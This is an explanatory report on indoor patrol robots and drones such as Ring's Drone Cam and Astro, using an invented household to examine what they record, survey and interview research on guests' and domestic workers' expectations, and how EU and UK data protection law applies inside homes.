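# Home security robots and the law of recording people indoors: consent, video retention and data minimisation

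## What does a home security robot record that a fixed camera does not?

A home security robot, or patrol robot, rolls or flies through a building by itself and films what it passes, so that someone can check for intruders or hazards without being there. It is a successor to the indoor security camera, a small device that stands on a shelf or hangs on a wall, films one room and sends the pictures to a phone. Most of the law and custom about filming people indoors developed around that older device. Someone chooses a fixed camera's position and field of view, and a visitor who notices the camera can work out roughly what it records.

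Unlike a fixed camera, a patrol robot moves between rooms, so it may film the kitchen at noon and a bedroom at night. Its software distinguishes people from furniture and, in some models, residents from strangers. The owner, meaning the person who holds the robot's account and chooses its settings, decides where it goes. Other residents may not have this control, and guests are even less likely to have it. "Guests" here means anyone in the home who does not live there, including overnight visitors and people who come to work.

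### The machines

Amazon introduced Astro, a wheeled home robot, in 2021. It has a screen on the front and a camera on a mast that rises like a periscope. Amazon presented it as much as a companion as a guard. Astro can find a person to deliver a reminder, take a family photograph, and follow someone around the house during a call. Owners who pay for a subscription can also send it on patrol, get an alert when it detects a person it does not recognise, and keep recordings in a searchable archive in their account, called the video history. The retention period, which is the time between making a recording and deleting it, is up to 180 days.

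Astro did not sell well. Amazon adapted it into a security product for small businesses and dropped that version seven months later, according to Inquisitr's *Ring unveils $249.99 indoor camera drone and $999.99 patrol robot* (2026). The status of the home version is less clear. Amazon sold it by invitation, and Slashdot's *Amazon's Ring Unveils Flying Drone and Robot To Patrol Homes and Businesses* (2026), which quotes CNBC, says it has had few upgrades since its debut. Reports of Ring's November 2026 launch do not mention a withdrawal of the home model or an end date for its support. Astro is best treated as a machine that some homes already have but that new buyers may not be able to get.

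In September 2020 Ring, the camera company that Amazon bought in 2018, announced the Always Home Cam, a small indoor drone. Fortune (2020) reported that the $250 drone was meant to save people from buying and installing several fixed cameras, and that it would record only in flight to ease privacy worries. According to Mozilla's privacy review, *Amazon Ring Always Home Cam* (2022), it could fly for about five minutes, on a single storey, along up to 50 preset paths, and it returned to its base if it met an obstacle. Accounts differ on whether any customer received one. Kiplinger told readers that they needed an invitation to buy it. Inquisitr states that it never shipped, and reports that Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, claimed the company "nearly shipped" two earlier models.

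On 10 November 2026 Ring announced two more robots. They differ in nearly every way that matters to the people they film, but they are easy to confuse because Ring launched them together.

The Ring Drone Cam is for homes. According to Ubergizmo's *Ring Launches an Indoor Flying Camera and a Wheeled Security Robot* (2026), it has no microphone or speaker, records only while flying, keeps its camera off in the dock, and can fly for up to eight minutes under controlled conditions. It costs $249.99. Ring plans to ship it in the United States on 27 January 2027 but cannot sell it until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment there, authorises it. Ring told reporters at the launch that certification was in progress. The FCC also bans foreign-made drones. According to Inquisitr, Siminoff responded that Ring assembles the drone in the United States and that it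 meets the rules.

Ring's Rover Cam is a two-wheeled security robot for businesses such as offices and warehouses. It costs $999.99 and is due to ship on 16 December 2026. It has microphones, two-way audio and a siren, and it can record from its charger when it detects a person, unless someone has put it into Sleep Mode, which retracts the camera mast. A button can turn off the microphones, camera and motors. According to Ubergizmo, the robot cannot use stairs, and Ring rates it for one floor of up to 5,000 square feet. The Rover is relevant to home robots mainly because Ring based it on Astro, Amazon's home robot. Nothing in its hardware would stop a company from selling a very similar robot to households again.

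Both robots need a paid plan for scheduled patrols and saved video history. A Ring representative put the price at $5 a month. An owner who does not subscribe has much less footage to keep, lose or hand over.

General-purpose humanoid robots are also coming to homes. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for one, Neo, in October 2025. Even when it isn't used for security, such a robot needs cameras for chores like loading a dishwasher. For hard tasks it may also depend on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely and sees through its cameras. Most of what follows also applies to humanoids, which film for more hours than security robots do.

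### An invented household

In an invented example, two adults live in a house with a child of eight. One adult is the owner, and the other never opened an account. A cleaner comes on Tuesdays, and a friend stays for a weekend. The robot makes six eight-minute patrols a day, and the owner keeps the video for 180 days. The robot is not a particular model. Its patrol length matches the Drone Cam's longest flight, and the retention period matches Astro's longest video history. It may or may not have a microphone, since models differ.

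Six patrols of eight minutes produce 48 minutes of video a day. After 180 days the archive holds 1,080 patrols and 144 hours of video, and it stays at that size because each new day's video replaces the oldest day's. The archive covers 25 or 26 Tuesdays, so if one patrol falls within each of the cleaner's visits, it holds more than three hours of video from the cleaner's working time. Video of a friend who stays for the first weekend of March is still in the archive in late August.

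### One patrol, step by step

The robot starts recording before its first patrol. McNeal (2026) explains in *Ring is launching a flying security camera to patrol your home* that the owner sets up the Drone Cam by carrying it around the home once, while Ring's navigation system, AI Pilot, builds a floor plan from what the camera sees. AI Pilot also suggests patrol points, where the drone will stop and look. Halfacree (2026) reports in *Amazon's Ring Branches Out Into Autonomous Robotics with the Upcoming Ring Drone* that Amazon's servers, not the drone, process the camera and sensor feeds from this walkthrough. Pictures of every room on the walk therefore leave the house, including rooms that the owner later keeps off the patrol route.

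Suppose the owner forgets to switch off the alarm and the cleaner opens the back door. The door sensor trips, and the drone leaves its dock for the patrol points that the owner chose for such an event. A Ring camera or another sensor can also trigger a patrol, and the owner can schedule one or start one from the app at any time.

During flight, AI Pilot tracks the robot's position and avoids furniture using the robot's cameras, vision models, onboard sensors and cloud processing. Cloud processing matters most for privacy. With on-device processing, a robot analyses pictures internally and could in principle cross a house without sending any to a company's servers. Inquisitr, citing a test by the technology site The Verge, reports that the Drone Cam depends entirely on an internet connection and can only land if the Wi-Fi fails. Siminoff attributes this design to cost. Ring had struggled to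 build a practical drone for less than $250, and about a year before the launch it started again with a simpler machine that relies on the cloud. In this case the cheaper robot sends more data out of the house, which weakens the case for leaving privacy to the market alone.

Next, software looks for people in the picture. It marks a region of the frame as "person" and tries to ignore objects such as a coat on a chair. Some robots also compare the person's face with faces the owner has enrolled; Astro's alerts about unrecognised people depend on this comparison. Press accounts of the Drone Cam's launch do not mention face comparison, though Ring offers it on some of its fixed cameras. The robot in the invented household does compare faces. It finds no match for the cleaner, whom nobody enrolled, and sends an alert to the owner's phone about an unrecognised person in the kitchen.

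After a patrol, the robot returns to its dock and its clip goes into the video history, which Ring encrypts while holding a copy of the keys for up to 24 hours. But a robot that steers through the cloud must already have sent out at least some of its sensor data during the flight. It is unclear from launch reports how much of that data is images, or how soon Ring's servers discard it.

The table lists the data a home security robot must produce, or usually produces, at each step. Makers differ in how much of it they keep.

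| Step | Data it creates |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Pictures of each room on the walkthrough; a floor plan; patrol points, often with room names |
| Trigger | The time; which sensor, schedule or user started the patrol; whether the alarm was on |
| Navigation | Camera frames and sensor readings along the route; the robot's position from moment to moment |
| Person detection | A label, "person" or "no person", with a time and a room |
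| Comparison with known people | A faceprint, which is a list of numbers computed from a face; a match with a name, or "unrecognised" |
| Alert | A message and perhaps a still picture on the phone of each user who gets alerts |
| Upload and storage | A dated clip in the video history, which the owner can search |

Two kinds of non-video data in this list deserve more attention than they usually get. The first is the floor plan. VentureBeat noted that even the 2020 drone worked from a map with named viewpoints, such as the kitchen or a bedroom. A labelled plan can show how many people the house sleeps, which room is the child's and how to get there from the back door. It is also kept longer than the video, because the robot still needs its map after the owner deletes every recording.

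A home security robot also records who was home. It tours the house six times a day and notes whom it finds. A tour that finds nobody shows that the house was empty at that hour. Over 180 days, the resulting 1,080 entries show the other adult's working pattern, when the child's school day ends, whether the cleaner is punctual, and which nights someone was in the spare bed. No one has to watch any video to learn this. A fixed camera in the hall can record comings and goings, but it cannot show which rooms people were in.

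### Fixed and moving cameras compared

A home security robot can record in a fixed camera's blind spots and in rooms where people had decided against a camera. Ring used both points to sell its robot. At the launch, Siminoff said customers had long asked to see into corners beyond the range of a fixed camera, and also for "peace of mind in the spots they'd never want one". Those spots are presumably bedrooms, bathrooms and the like. He also told CNBC that people like indoor cameras but do not necessarily want them everywhere around the home. A household with one camera in the hall has chosen, perhaps without discussing it, not to record in the bedrooms. The robot can record there without staying. That may be a fair trade for the owner, but the other adult, the child and the weekend friend also benefited from having no camera in those rooms, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the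 change.

A home security robot also records from changing viewpoints. A fixed camera films a room from one spot, even if it turns, like the pan-tilt indoor model that Amazon describes. People who live with it learn what is out of view, and they take private phone calls there, behind the kitchen island for example. The Drone Cam has a 148-degree field of view, can turn through a full circle and films from the air. The Rover's mast lets it film over counters and shelves. *Amazon's Ring launches flying security drones, patrol robots to guard homes, businesses* (Casiano, 2026) describes the two as robots for areas that fixed cameras miss. Owners want that coverage during a burglary, but the rest of the time people use those areas to stay out of view. A camera that comes close may also record details that a wall camera would blur, such as a letter on the table or the label on a pill bottle.

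Ring's 2020 drone flew only along programmed routes, and nobody could steer it by hand, according to Dezeen's *Amazon launches autonomous flying security camera for the home*. It flew automatically only when the alarm was in Away Mode, the setting for an empty house; otherwise someone had to start the flight from the app. A flight that the alarm set off would normally find an intruder or nobody. The 2026 drone keeps the preset patrol points but adds scheduled flights, and the launch coverage mentions no requirement that the house be empty. This large change has drawn little comment. The invented household's six daily patrols will mostly find the people who live there. The owner knows the timetable, but the cleaner learns of the ten o'clock patrol only when the drone comes through the door.

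A home security robot is noisier than a fixed camera, which is so small and silent that a guest can spend a weekend in front of it without noticing. The Drone Cam has a light that shows when it is recording, and its propellers buzz loudly. Amazon presented the noise as a privacy feature in 2020, when it said it had built the first drone to be loud and, as SlashGear quoted from the event, described this as "privacy you can hear". In 2026, Ring gives a different reason for the noise. In a statement quoted in Halfacree, the company says both robots are "designed to be seen and heard", so that an intruder knows the machine has spotted them. The Rover has a light tower for this purpose, which shines on the ceiling and also helps users keep track of where the robot is.

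The noise of a moving robot gives people real notice that they are being filmed, and better notice than most fixed cameras give. But it doesn't warn someone who is asleep, deaf or in the shower. It also comes at the same time as the filming, so a person who is getting dressed hears the robot and is on camera a second or two later. A Rover that records from its charger makes no movement noise and is effectively a fixed camera. The friend in the spare room can tell from a drone's buzz that it is filming, but not that the clip will be kept until August.

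The home drone records less than the fixed camera it replaces in only one respect, which is sound. Many indoor cameras, including Ring's, have a microphone so that the owner can talk through them. The Drone Cam has no microphone, so it cannot record conversations. Its owner therefore avoids a good deal of US law, much of which treats recording speech more severely than taking pictures. Astro and the Rover do have microphones, which move with them from room to room.

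There is a reasonable case that, taken together, these differences make the robot less intrusive than a fixed camera. Popular Science's *Amazon's home security drone may actually be less creepy* made this case for the 2020 model, which had five minutes of flight time and no built-in microphone. An always-on camera, whose sensor runs all the time whether or not it stores the pictures, watches its room for 1,440 minutes a day, while the robot in the invented household films for 48. If the robot divides each patrol evenly among six rooms, it films each room for 80 seconds at a time and eight minutes a day, about half of one per cent of the time an always-on camera would watch it.

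The comparison is fair but incomplete, and it makes the robot look less intrusive than it is for two reasons. First, most fixed cameras use event-triggered recording, storing video only after motion, a sound or a sensor alarm. In a quiet room that may come to a few minutes a day or none, while a robot on a scheduled patrol films its full eight minutes whether or not anything has happened. Second, counting minutes ignores what is filmed. Eight minutes a day of a bedroom, at hours that the person in it did not choose, are more intrusive than eight minutes of a hallway, and few households would have accepted them from a camera on the wall. A robot that flew only when the house was empty would be better than a fixed camera in nearly every respect, but one that tours an occupied house six times a day is hard to defend as the milder option, however short its flights.

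### Personal data, controllers and consent

European and UK data protection law applies to personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. The clip of the cleaner is personal data, and so is the log entry "unrecognised person, kitchen, 10.14, Tuesday", since anyone who knows the household can tell who that was. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and has most of the legal duties. In the invented household, the controller might be the owner, who sends the robot upstairs, or the maker, which decides what its servers do with the pictures, or each of them for a different part. One of the controller's duties is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than is necessary for a stated purpose. An owner may be exempt from all these duties under the household exemption, which excludes a person's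 purely personal or household activity from data protection law.

"Consent" is the word most likely to mislead, because people use it for at least four things. In everyday use it means going along with something, as when a friend sees the robot, shrugs and stays for dinner. In European and UK data protection law it means a free, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of agreement, which the person can later withdraw. It is only one of several grounds a controller may rely on, so filming without it is not automatically unlawful. US law on recording conversations uses the word more narrowly. Some states require only one participant to agree (one-party consent), and others require every participant to agree (all-party consent). The fourth use is the owner's tap on "I agree" when setting up the app, which makes a contract with the company but cannot supply the agreement of anyone else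 in the house. A cleaner who looks up at the robot, says nothing and goes on mopping has perhaps consented in the everyday sense, but European data protection law does not treat that silence as consent.

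## What do residents, guests and domestic workers expect of cameras in a home?

A cleaner who keeps working around a security robot without objecting may mind it a great deal or not at all, so researchers have asked people directly. Some studies asked survey participants to imagine being owners, friends staying overnight, housemates or domestic workers, and others interviewed people who do domestic work. Several of these studies are based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004.

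### One clip in five parts

Under the theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in the way people expect in a given setting. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, describe each flow of information by five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Changing any one part can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. In their example, a patient gives medical records to a doctor in confidence but would hesitate to give them to a boss. Legal scholars had earlier favoured notice and choice, which, as *The danger of contextual integrity* describes it, let a company use personal data in any way that its terms of service disclosed.

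Suppose the last patrol on Saturday reaches the spare room while the weekend friend is reading in bed.

| Part | In the friend's clip | The same clip with only this part changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The robot, which uploads the clip | The owner, filming by hand with a phone |
| Recipient | The owner, through the video history | An employee of the robot's maker |
| Subject | The friend | The owner, reading in the same bed |
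| Type | Video of a person in nightclothes | A log entry that someone was in the spare room |
| Terms | Kept for 180 days; the friend heard about the robot on arrival | Deleted on Monday, after the friend has gone home |

The friend trusts the owner and might not mind the owner knowing that the spare room was occupied. The problem is the type of information and the terms on which it was collected and kept. The owner bought the robot to look for intruders, but it recorded the friend in bed and is storing the footage until late August.

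The theory is less help with new machines than with doctors, because it judges a flow of information against existing norms, and households have no established norms for flying cameras in spare rooms. Apthorpe and colleagues explain that in such cases the theory looks to the aims and values of the setting. Hosts and guests can disagree about those. Norms also change as devices spread. In *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022), one nanny said that a camera in the house once meant that the family did not trust you, but that cameras had since become commonplace. If being common counts as being accepted, people who never agreed to a camera lose their grounds for objecting because other people bought one.

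### What most people accept and reject

Apthorpe and colleagues turned the five parts into a survey. They combined eight household devices, including a security camera, with lists of recipients, types of information and terms, which produced 3,840 flows. Each of 1,731 US adults rated a share of these flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), and most flows scored below zero. Consent was the only condition with a positive average rating for every recipient, ranging from 0.58 to 1.38. The averages ranged from −0.82 to 0.40 for notice and from −1.53 to −0.87 for indefinite storage. Permission in a privacy policy raised ratings a little, but the average stayed negative for nearly every recipient.

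These figures suggest that people distinguish sharply between being asked for consent and being notified. But the person in the recording was always the device's owner, so the high scores for consent apply to someone who had bought the device and could unplug it.

In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 761 US adults to play either the owner of a device or a bystander whom it records. The bystander was an overnight friend, a domestic worker, an Airbnb guest or a housemate, and the device was a camera, a smart speaker or a smart lock. Participants gave 33,674 ratings of what might happen to the bystander's data. Who received the data and why affected those ratings most. Participants accepted the use of data for safety and criminal investigation in many scenarios, but for product recommendations in none. The odds of a favourable rating were 82% lower when the purpose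 was monitoring someone's work than when it was keeping people in the home safe.

Frik and colleagues also varied how much the owner had told the bystander, and this made no significant difference to the ratings. Yet when they asked in an open question what controls bystanders should have, the most common answer was disclosure, given by 21% of all participants and 29% of those with a camera in their scenario. Both results make sense if people want to know about a camera but do not think that knowing about it entitles anyone to share the pictures. Frik and colleagues suggest that disclosure may matter more for recording than for later sharing, and their survey was about sharing.

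Bernd and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States in late 2019, 22 of whom had worked with an indoor camera running. Several saw it as a sign of respect when an employer told them about a camera, and one thought a hidden camera meant the family expected to be lied to. A few preferred not to know about cameras because knowing would make them self-conscious.

People object most strongly to cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. Frik and colleagues found near agreement on this in earlier research, and more varied views about shared rooms, so they placed every device in their own survey in a shared room. Even their most relaxed participants were rating a camera that never enters a bedroom, but the robot filmed the friend in one.

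The evidence on sound is less consistent. Frik and colleagues found no significant difference between audio and video recordings, but smart speakers had 43% lower odds of a favourable rating than cameras, and many participants did not want a speaker to record private conversations. One au pair told Bernd and colleagues that audio would not bother her in a house where she only worked, but that she preferred video alone in a house where she also lived. Ring's drone meets that preference because it has no microphone.

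People also care who sees the footage. In the survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, the owner's immediate family was an acceptable recipient under every condition. Participants in *Who Cares?* generally rejected sharing a bystander's data with anyone but the owner, with exceptions mainly for safety and crime. A robot that relies on cloud servers to navigate fits this norm poorly because it routinely sends pictures out of the house. However, the survey asked about a company's employees, and people might be more accepting of a server that processes each frame and then discards it.

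### Where owners and the people they film disagree

At the end of their survey, Frik and colleagues asked which general practices were acceptable for bystanders' data.

| Practice | Acceptable to those playing owners | Acceptable to those playing bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| The owner shares the data | 44% | 25% |
| Deletion as soon as the purpose is met | 77% | 67% |
| Deletion after one month | 64% | 53% |
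| Storage until the bystander asks for deletion | 49% | 39% |
| Indefinite storage | 10% | 5% |

These gaps are modest, except on sharing by the owner. The participant's role made no significant difference to the main ratings once other factors were controlled for. Owners seem to hold much the same norms as everyone else but to allow themselves more exceptions. They were twice as likely to say that bystanders need no privacy controls (12% against 6%).

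The invented household keeps video for about six months, but barely half of bystanders would accept one month. One participant in the owner's role wanted to keep video for three days after the guest left, to check that nothing was broken. That reason would justify keeping the friend's clip until Wednesday.

In a few scenarios the disagreement was reversed. Participants playing overnight guests accepted the use of smart-lock records to enforce house rules, while those playing hosts did not. Frik and colleagues suspect that people who depend on someone's hospitality feel obliged to agree.

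Owners can also misjudge how the people they film feel about cameras. *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* (Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues, 2025) compared the nanny interviews with interviews of 16 parents who employed nannies. Nannies often hesitated to ask about cameras, and parents assumed that nannies did not care. The owner in the invented household could easily make the same mistake about the cleaner.

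Camera makers' privacy policies offer little to people other than the owner. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, analysed the policies of 20 doorbell and camera brands. All 20 explain what control owners have over their data. Eleven clearly acknowledge that the device may record other people, five do so in part and four do not. None provides a full way for those people to learn of the recording and object to it. Eight, including Ring's, provide a partial way, often by making the owner responsible. Google Nest, for example, tells owners that they may need to display a notice or obtain visitors' explicit consent.

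A recording light shows visitors that they are being recorded, whether or not the maker's policy mentions them. They have to find out from the owner how long the clip is kept and who can open it, but the owner may not know and has little reason to invite an objection.

### Airbnb's ban on indoor cameras

Airbnb used to let hosts keep a camera in a common area, such as a hallway or living room, if it was visible and the listing mentioned it before the guest booked. It banned cameras in sleeping areas and bathrooms. In March 2024 the company announced that from 30 April it would ban indoor security cameras in listings worldwide, whatever their location or purpose and even if the host disclosed them.

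Airbnb hosts may still use outdoor cameras if they disclose them and their general location before guests book. The cameras must not film the interior or places such as an enclosed outdoor shower. Hosts may also use devices that measure noise without recording it in common areas, if they disclose them. A host who breaks the rules can lose the listing or the account. Airbnb said it wanted a simpler policy and more privacy for guests, and it expected the ban on indoor cameras to affect few hosts because most listings reported no camera.

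The old rule provided close to the best form of disclosure. Guests learned of the camera before they paid and could book another place instead, so they had more choice than a friend who comes to stay for the weekend. But they still had to work out from the listing what the camera covered and trust the host about the rest. Under a ban, a guest who finds a camera indoors knows that the host has broken the rule.

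Airbnb's decision is weaker evidence against disclosure than it appears, because the company gave up little by imposing the ban. Many hosts are also away during the stay, so they lose no protection for themselves. The owner in the invented household lives with the robot all year and has a stronger claim to keep using it. The nearest equivalent to the ban in that household would be keeping the robot switched off in its dock while someone is staying over.

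### Who can say no?

Suppose the owner tells the friend about the robot when the friend arrives to stay. The friend, who probably has nowhere else to sleep, can leave, ask the owner to turn off a security device, or put up with it. One participant in *Who Cares?* would refuse to stay in any home with such a device, but most friends would find that hard to say on arrival.

A guest who asks for some control over a host's devices might well get it. Studies that Abu-Salma and colleagues review found hosts open to this, provided that it did not make the devices less useful or spoil how they looked. The same research found visitors more conscious than owners of how awkward it is to ask. An owner can remove most of that awkwardness by writing to a friend a week before a weekend visit and offering to keep the robot docked. The friend can then easily refuse to be recorded, so agreeing is a real choice.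 A friend who is told only on arrival has little room to choose freely.

A cleaner who refuses to be recorded may lose work. "They're your boss. You can't really say no to them," one nanny told Bernd and colleagues. Very few of the 25 participants thought they could set conditions on how an employer used a camera. One still thought the settings were up to her employers, even though they had offered to take the cameras down. Most thought it wrong to expect employers to ask "permission", though some who rejected that word thought employers should seek "consent", because they wanted a say but not the final decision.

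The nannies' fears were partly based on experience. One had left a family who constantly checked the cameras and texted her corrections, and another said that an employer had used camera footage as the official excuse for firing her. Others saw advantages, such as footage that could prove a child had simply fallen, and many thought parents were entitled to watch over their children. The cleaner in the invented household benefits less from being recorded, since the cleaner does not look after a child and the robot reports an unrecognised person every Tuesday.

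This imbalance makes the survey figures harder to interpret. In *Who Cares?*, the odds of a favourable rating were 166% higher for flows of data about domestic workers than for flows about housemates. Cameras may seem more appropriate in a workplace. Frik and colleagues think power explains part of the difference, and the interviews support this view. People may rate a practice as acceptable because they cannot imagine objecting to it.

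The eight-year-old can neither leave nor judge what six months of storage means, so the parents decide. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 US adults about domestic social robots, and most had some privacy or security concern about a child as the main user. One worried that the robot might film her daughter getting changed. But in interviews cited by Abu-Salma and colleagues, adolescents wanted smart doorbells and locks to collect less data than their parents wanted. Even at eight, a child can say, if asked, that the robot should stay out of the bedroom.

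Whoever installs a device tends to decide how the household uses it, according to studies in the same review, even though the other adult has as good a claim to the house and should find it easy to refuse. Residents who get on well mostly do not mind. Yet in a study that Frik and colleagues cite, people set stricter consent requirements for devices belonging to someone they lived with than for those belonging to a rental host. This makes sense, since a guest puts up with a camera for a weekend and a partner for years. If a couple is on bad terms, the owner's account also gives the owner a record of where the other adult was at six points each day.

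Notice may not work at all for a person with dementia, who can agree to the robot at breakfast and not know what it is by noon. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* that older people, whom such systems are usually meant to benefit, do not always operate them, and that relatives often handle the setup. Most of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed were comfortable buying a robot for an elderly relative, but most were under 65 and many were thinking of their own parents, so they were answering as buyers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend blurring views where detail is unnecessary and storing summaries instead of raw video, measures that still protect a person who has forgotten agreeing to the robot.

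### From survey answers to behaviour, and from fixed cameras to robots

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. The two large surveys asked about imaginary situations, and the nannies described real jobs from memory. *Critical-Playful Speculations with Cameras in the Home* comes closer to daily life because 16 people from ten households took part in filming activities at home for six weeks. But they followed a programme designed by the researchers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an unprepared guest would act.

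Observing how people behave around cameras, normally a useful check on surveys, could also mislead here. A nanny who keeps working under a camera may object to it but find leaving the job worse. A guest who behaves naturally may not have noticed the device, and *How to Respect Bystanders' Privacy in Smart Homes* (2024) describes guests as often unaware of what a smart home contains.

There is even less research on moving cameras. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 publications about values in social robotics and classed only one as being about the home. But it excluded service robots, so a study of a patrol robot might not have qualified. Its list of concerns includes bystanders' consent and intrusion into private spaces.

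The study by Bell and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. In March and April 2024, they showed their 19 participants a specification that combined the features of five robots on sale, one of which was Astro. The specification included navigation, mapping and face recognition. About half the participants worried about audio and video collection, but only a few worried about the robot's ability to move around.

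Few participants thought about the robot's movement, but this does not show that people do not mind a camera that moves. About half had not heard of social robots, and one said that she would not know where to begin with concerns until she had experience of one. All of them owned smart-home devices, and they mostly imagined themselves as buyers. When one mentioned house guests, she worried that they might get access to the robot. The few who did consider movement saw that it made other risks worse. One imagined the robot going through her purse and looking at her credit cards.

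People's views on who receives footage, why it is recorded and how it is stored should apply to robots with little change, because a clip in the video history is the same file whichever camera made it. Their views on where a camera can be are harder to apply. In *Who Cares?*, 15% of participants whose scenario involved a camera suggested limits on its location. A guest can see whether a fixed camera is within such a limit, but on a patrol robot the limit is a setting in the owner's app, so the guest has to rely on what the owner says.

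## Does European and UK data protection law apply inside a private home?

If data protection law covers the owner's use of the robot, the friend and the cleaner can ask what it records, get copies and object. They have none of these rights against the owner if the household exemption applies. The leading cases concern information that left the home or cameras that looked out of it, so the position of a robot that stays indoors depends largely on how regulators interpret those cases.

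### The household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers automated processing of personal data, which includes filming people and storing the video. Article 2(2)(c) exempts processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A natural person is a human being rather than a company. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the exemption in Article 2 of its own version, the UK GDPR.

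Courts use the regulation's recitals, its introductory paragraphs, to interpret the articles. Recital 18 describes a personal or household activity as one with no connection to a professional or commercial activity, and gives examples such as letters, address books and social networking. The aim is to spare someone who photographs a birthday party from needing a legal basis, a privacy notice and a deletion schedule.

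The exemption's wording comes from the 1995 Data Protection Directive. *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* (Van Alsenoy, 2016) describes how the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, tried to widen the exemption during the GDPR negotiations, while the European Parliament wanted to keep it narrow. They compromised by keeping the directive's wording and rewriting the recital. Rulings on the directive are therefore still the main guide to what the exemption means.

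### Lindqvist, Ryneš and Fairhurst

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a parish church in Sweden, set up web pages about her fellow parish workers. The pages mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. In 2003 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the household exemption from EU data protection law did not cover her, because it applies only to activities in the course of private or family life and she had made the information available to an indefinite number of people.

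The CJEU's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), describes how unknown people repeatedly attacked František Ryneš's family home in the Czech Republic, breaking the windows several times. In response, Ryneš put up a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In October 2007 someone shot out a window with a catapult, and police used the recording to identify two suspects. One of them complained to the Czech data protection regulator, which fined Ryneš.

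The CJEU held that the household exemption did not cover Ryneš's camera because it pointed outwards from his private setting and filmed a public space. But it also told the Czech court to consider his interest in protecting his family and property. Without the exemption, Ryneš had to justify the filming, and he may well have been able to. Woods (2014) noted in *Bringing data protection home* that the ruling could also apply to recording devices other than fixed cameras that individuals use in public spaces.

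In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), heard in the County Court at Oxford, Mary Fairhurst sued a neighbour over his Ring doorbell, a Ring camera on his shed and another on a nearby house, pointing down a shared driveway past her garden. The judge found that he had misled her about what the cameras recorded. Fairhurst won her claims for harassment and breach of data protection law but lost her claim for nuisance.

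The judge accepted the doorbell's video because it would normally catch Fairhurst only incidentally, as she walked past, and the neighbour had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. But she held that recording sound with the doorbell and both cameras was unlawful. A witness had tested the same models at his own house by counting aloud as he walked away from them. The doorbell picked up his voice reliably at up to about 68 feet, although at its lowest motion setting it started recording reliably only when someone came within 17 feet. It could therefore record people who did not know it was there. The judge thought the neighbour could have prevented crime with a shorter-range microphone or none at all, so recording the sound breached the principle of data minimisation.

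Liu and colleagues call the case an important precedent, but a county court's judgment does not bind other courts. Neither side disputed that the neighbour was a controller, so the judge did not need to decide how far the household exemption extends. Her reasoning about sound still suits a robot. A robot in the hall films only the hall, but its microphone may pick up a conversation in the kitchen between people who cannot see it and have no reason to think it is recording them.

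### What regulators say about cameras indoors

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) that a camera inside a private home "may" fall under the exemption. Besides the tests from *Lindqvist* and *Ryneš*, the EDPB says the owner should consider whether they have a personal relationship with the people on camera, whether the scale or frequency of filming suggests a professional activity, and how badly the filming could affect those people. No single factor is decisive. In one of the EDPB's examples, a person who films a fenced garden that only the family regularly enters is exempt.

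The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a simpler test in its public advice, *Home CCTV systems*. The ICO says data protection law applies if a home camera captures someone else's property, a public area or a communal space. It is reviewing this advice because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so the advice may change.

*ICO guidance on domestic CCTV*, a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, objects that the law is about the purpose of the processing and does not mention where a camera is or how far its view extends. The objection is fair because, although a boundary is easy for a householder to apply, the EDPB's three factors are closer to the words "personal or household activity".

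The same post quotes earlier ICO advice that the rules covered only fixed cameras and not "roaming cameras", such as drones used for domestic purposes. The blogger knew of no law that supported this distinction and thought roaming cameras could be more intrusive than fixed ones. The ICO's current page no longer contains the statement, so the owner of a patrol robot should not rely on it.

### Five uses of the robot

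The exemption almost certainly applies to a robot that films only the owner, the other adult and the child, because this closely resembles the camera in the fenced garden. The friend's weekend visit probably makes no difference, since the owner and the friend have a personal relationship and the filming is not professional. Six patrols a day and video of the friend in bed count against the owner under the EDPB's other two factors, but probably not enough to lose the exemption. An owner who searched the archive to follow the other adult's movements during a separation would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because of the harm this could do.

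Suppose one patrol point faces the living-room window, and the robot films people on the pavement. Ryneš's camera pointed outwards all the time, and the EDPB describes his case as one of constant recording. A few seconds of pavement in each eight-minute patrol may not count as constant recording. In one of the ICO's examples, however, a neighbour whose door camera films part of a communal hallway must follow data protection rules even though the camera does not record continuously. An owner in the UK should therefore assume that filming the pavement, or the shared hallway outside a flat, ends the household exemption. The position in the EU is less certain. In either place, the owner can avoid the problem by turning the patrol point away from the window.

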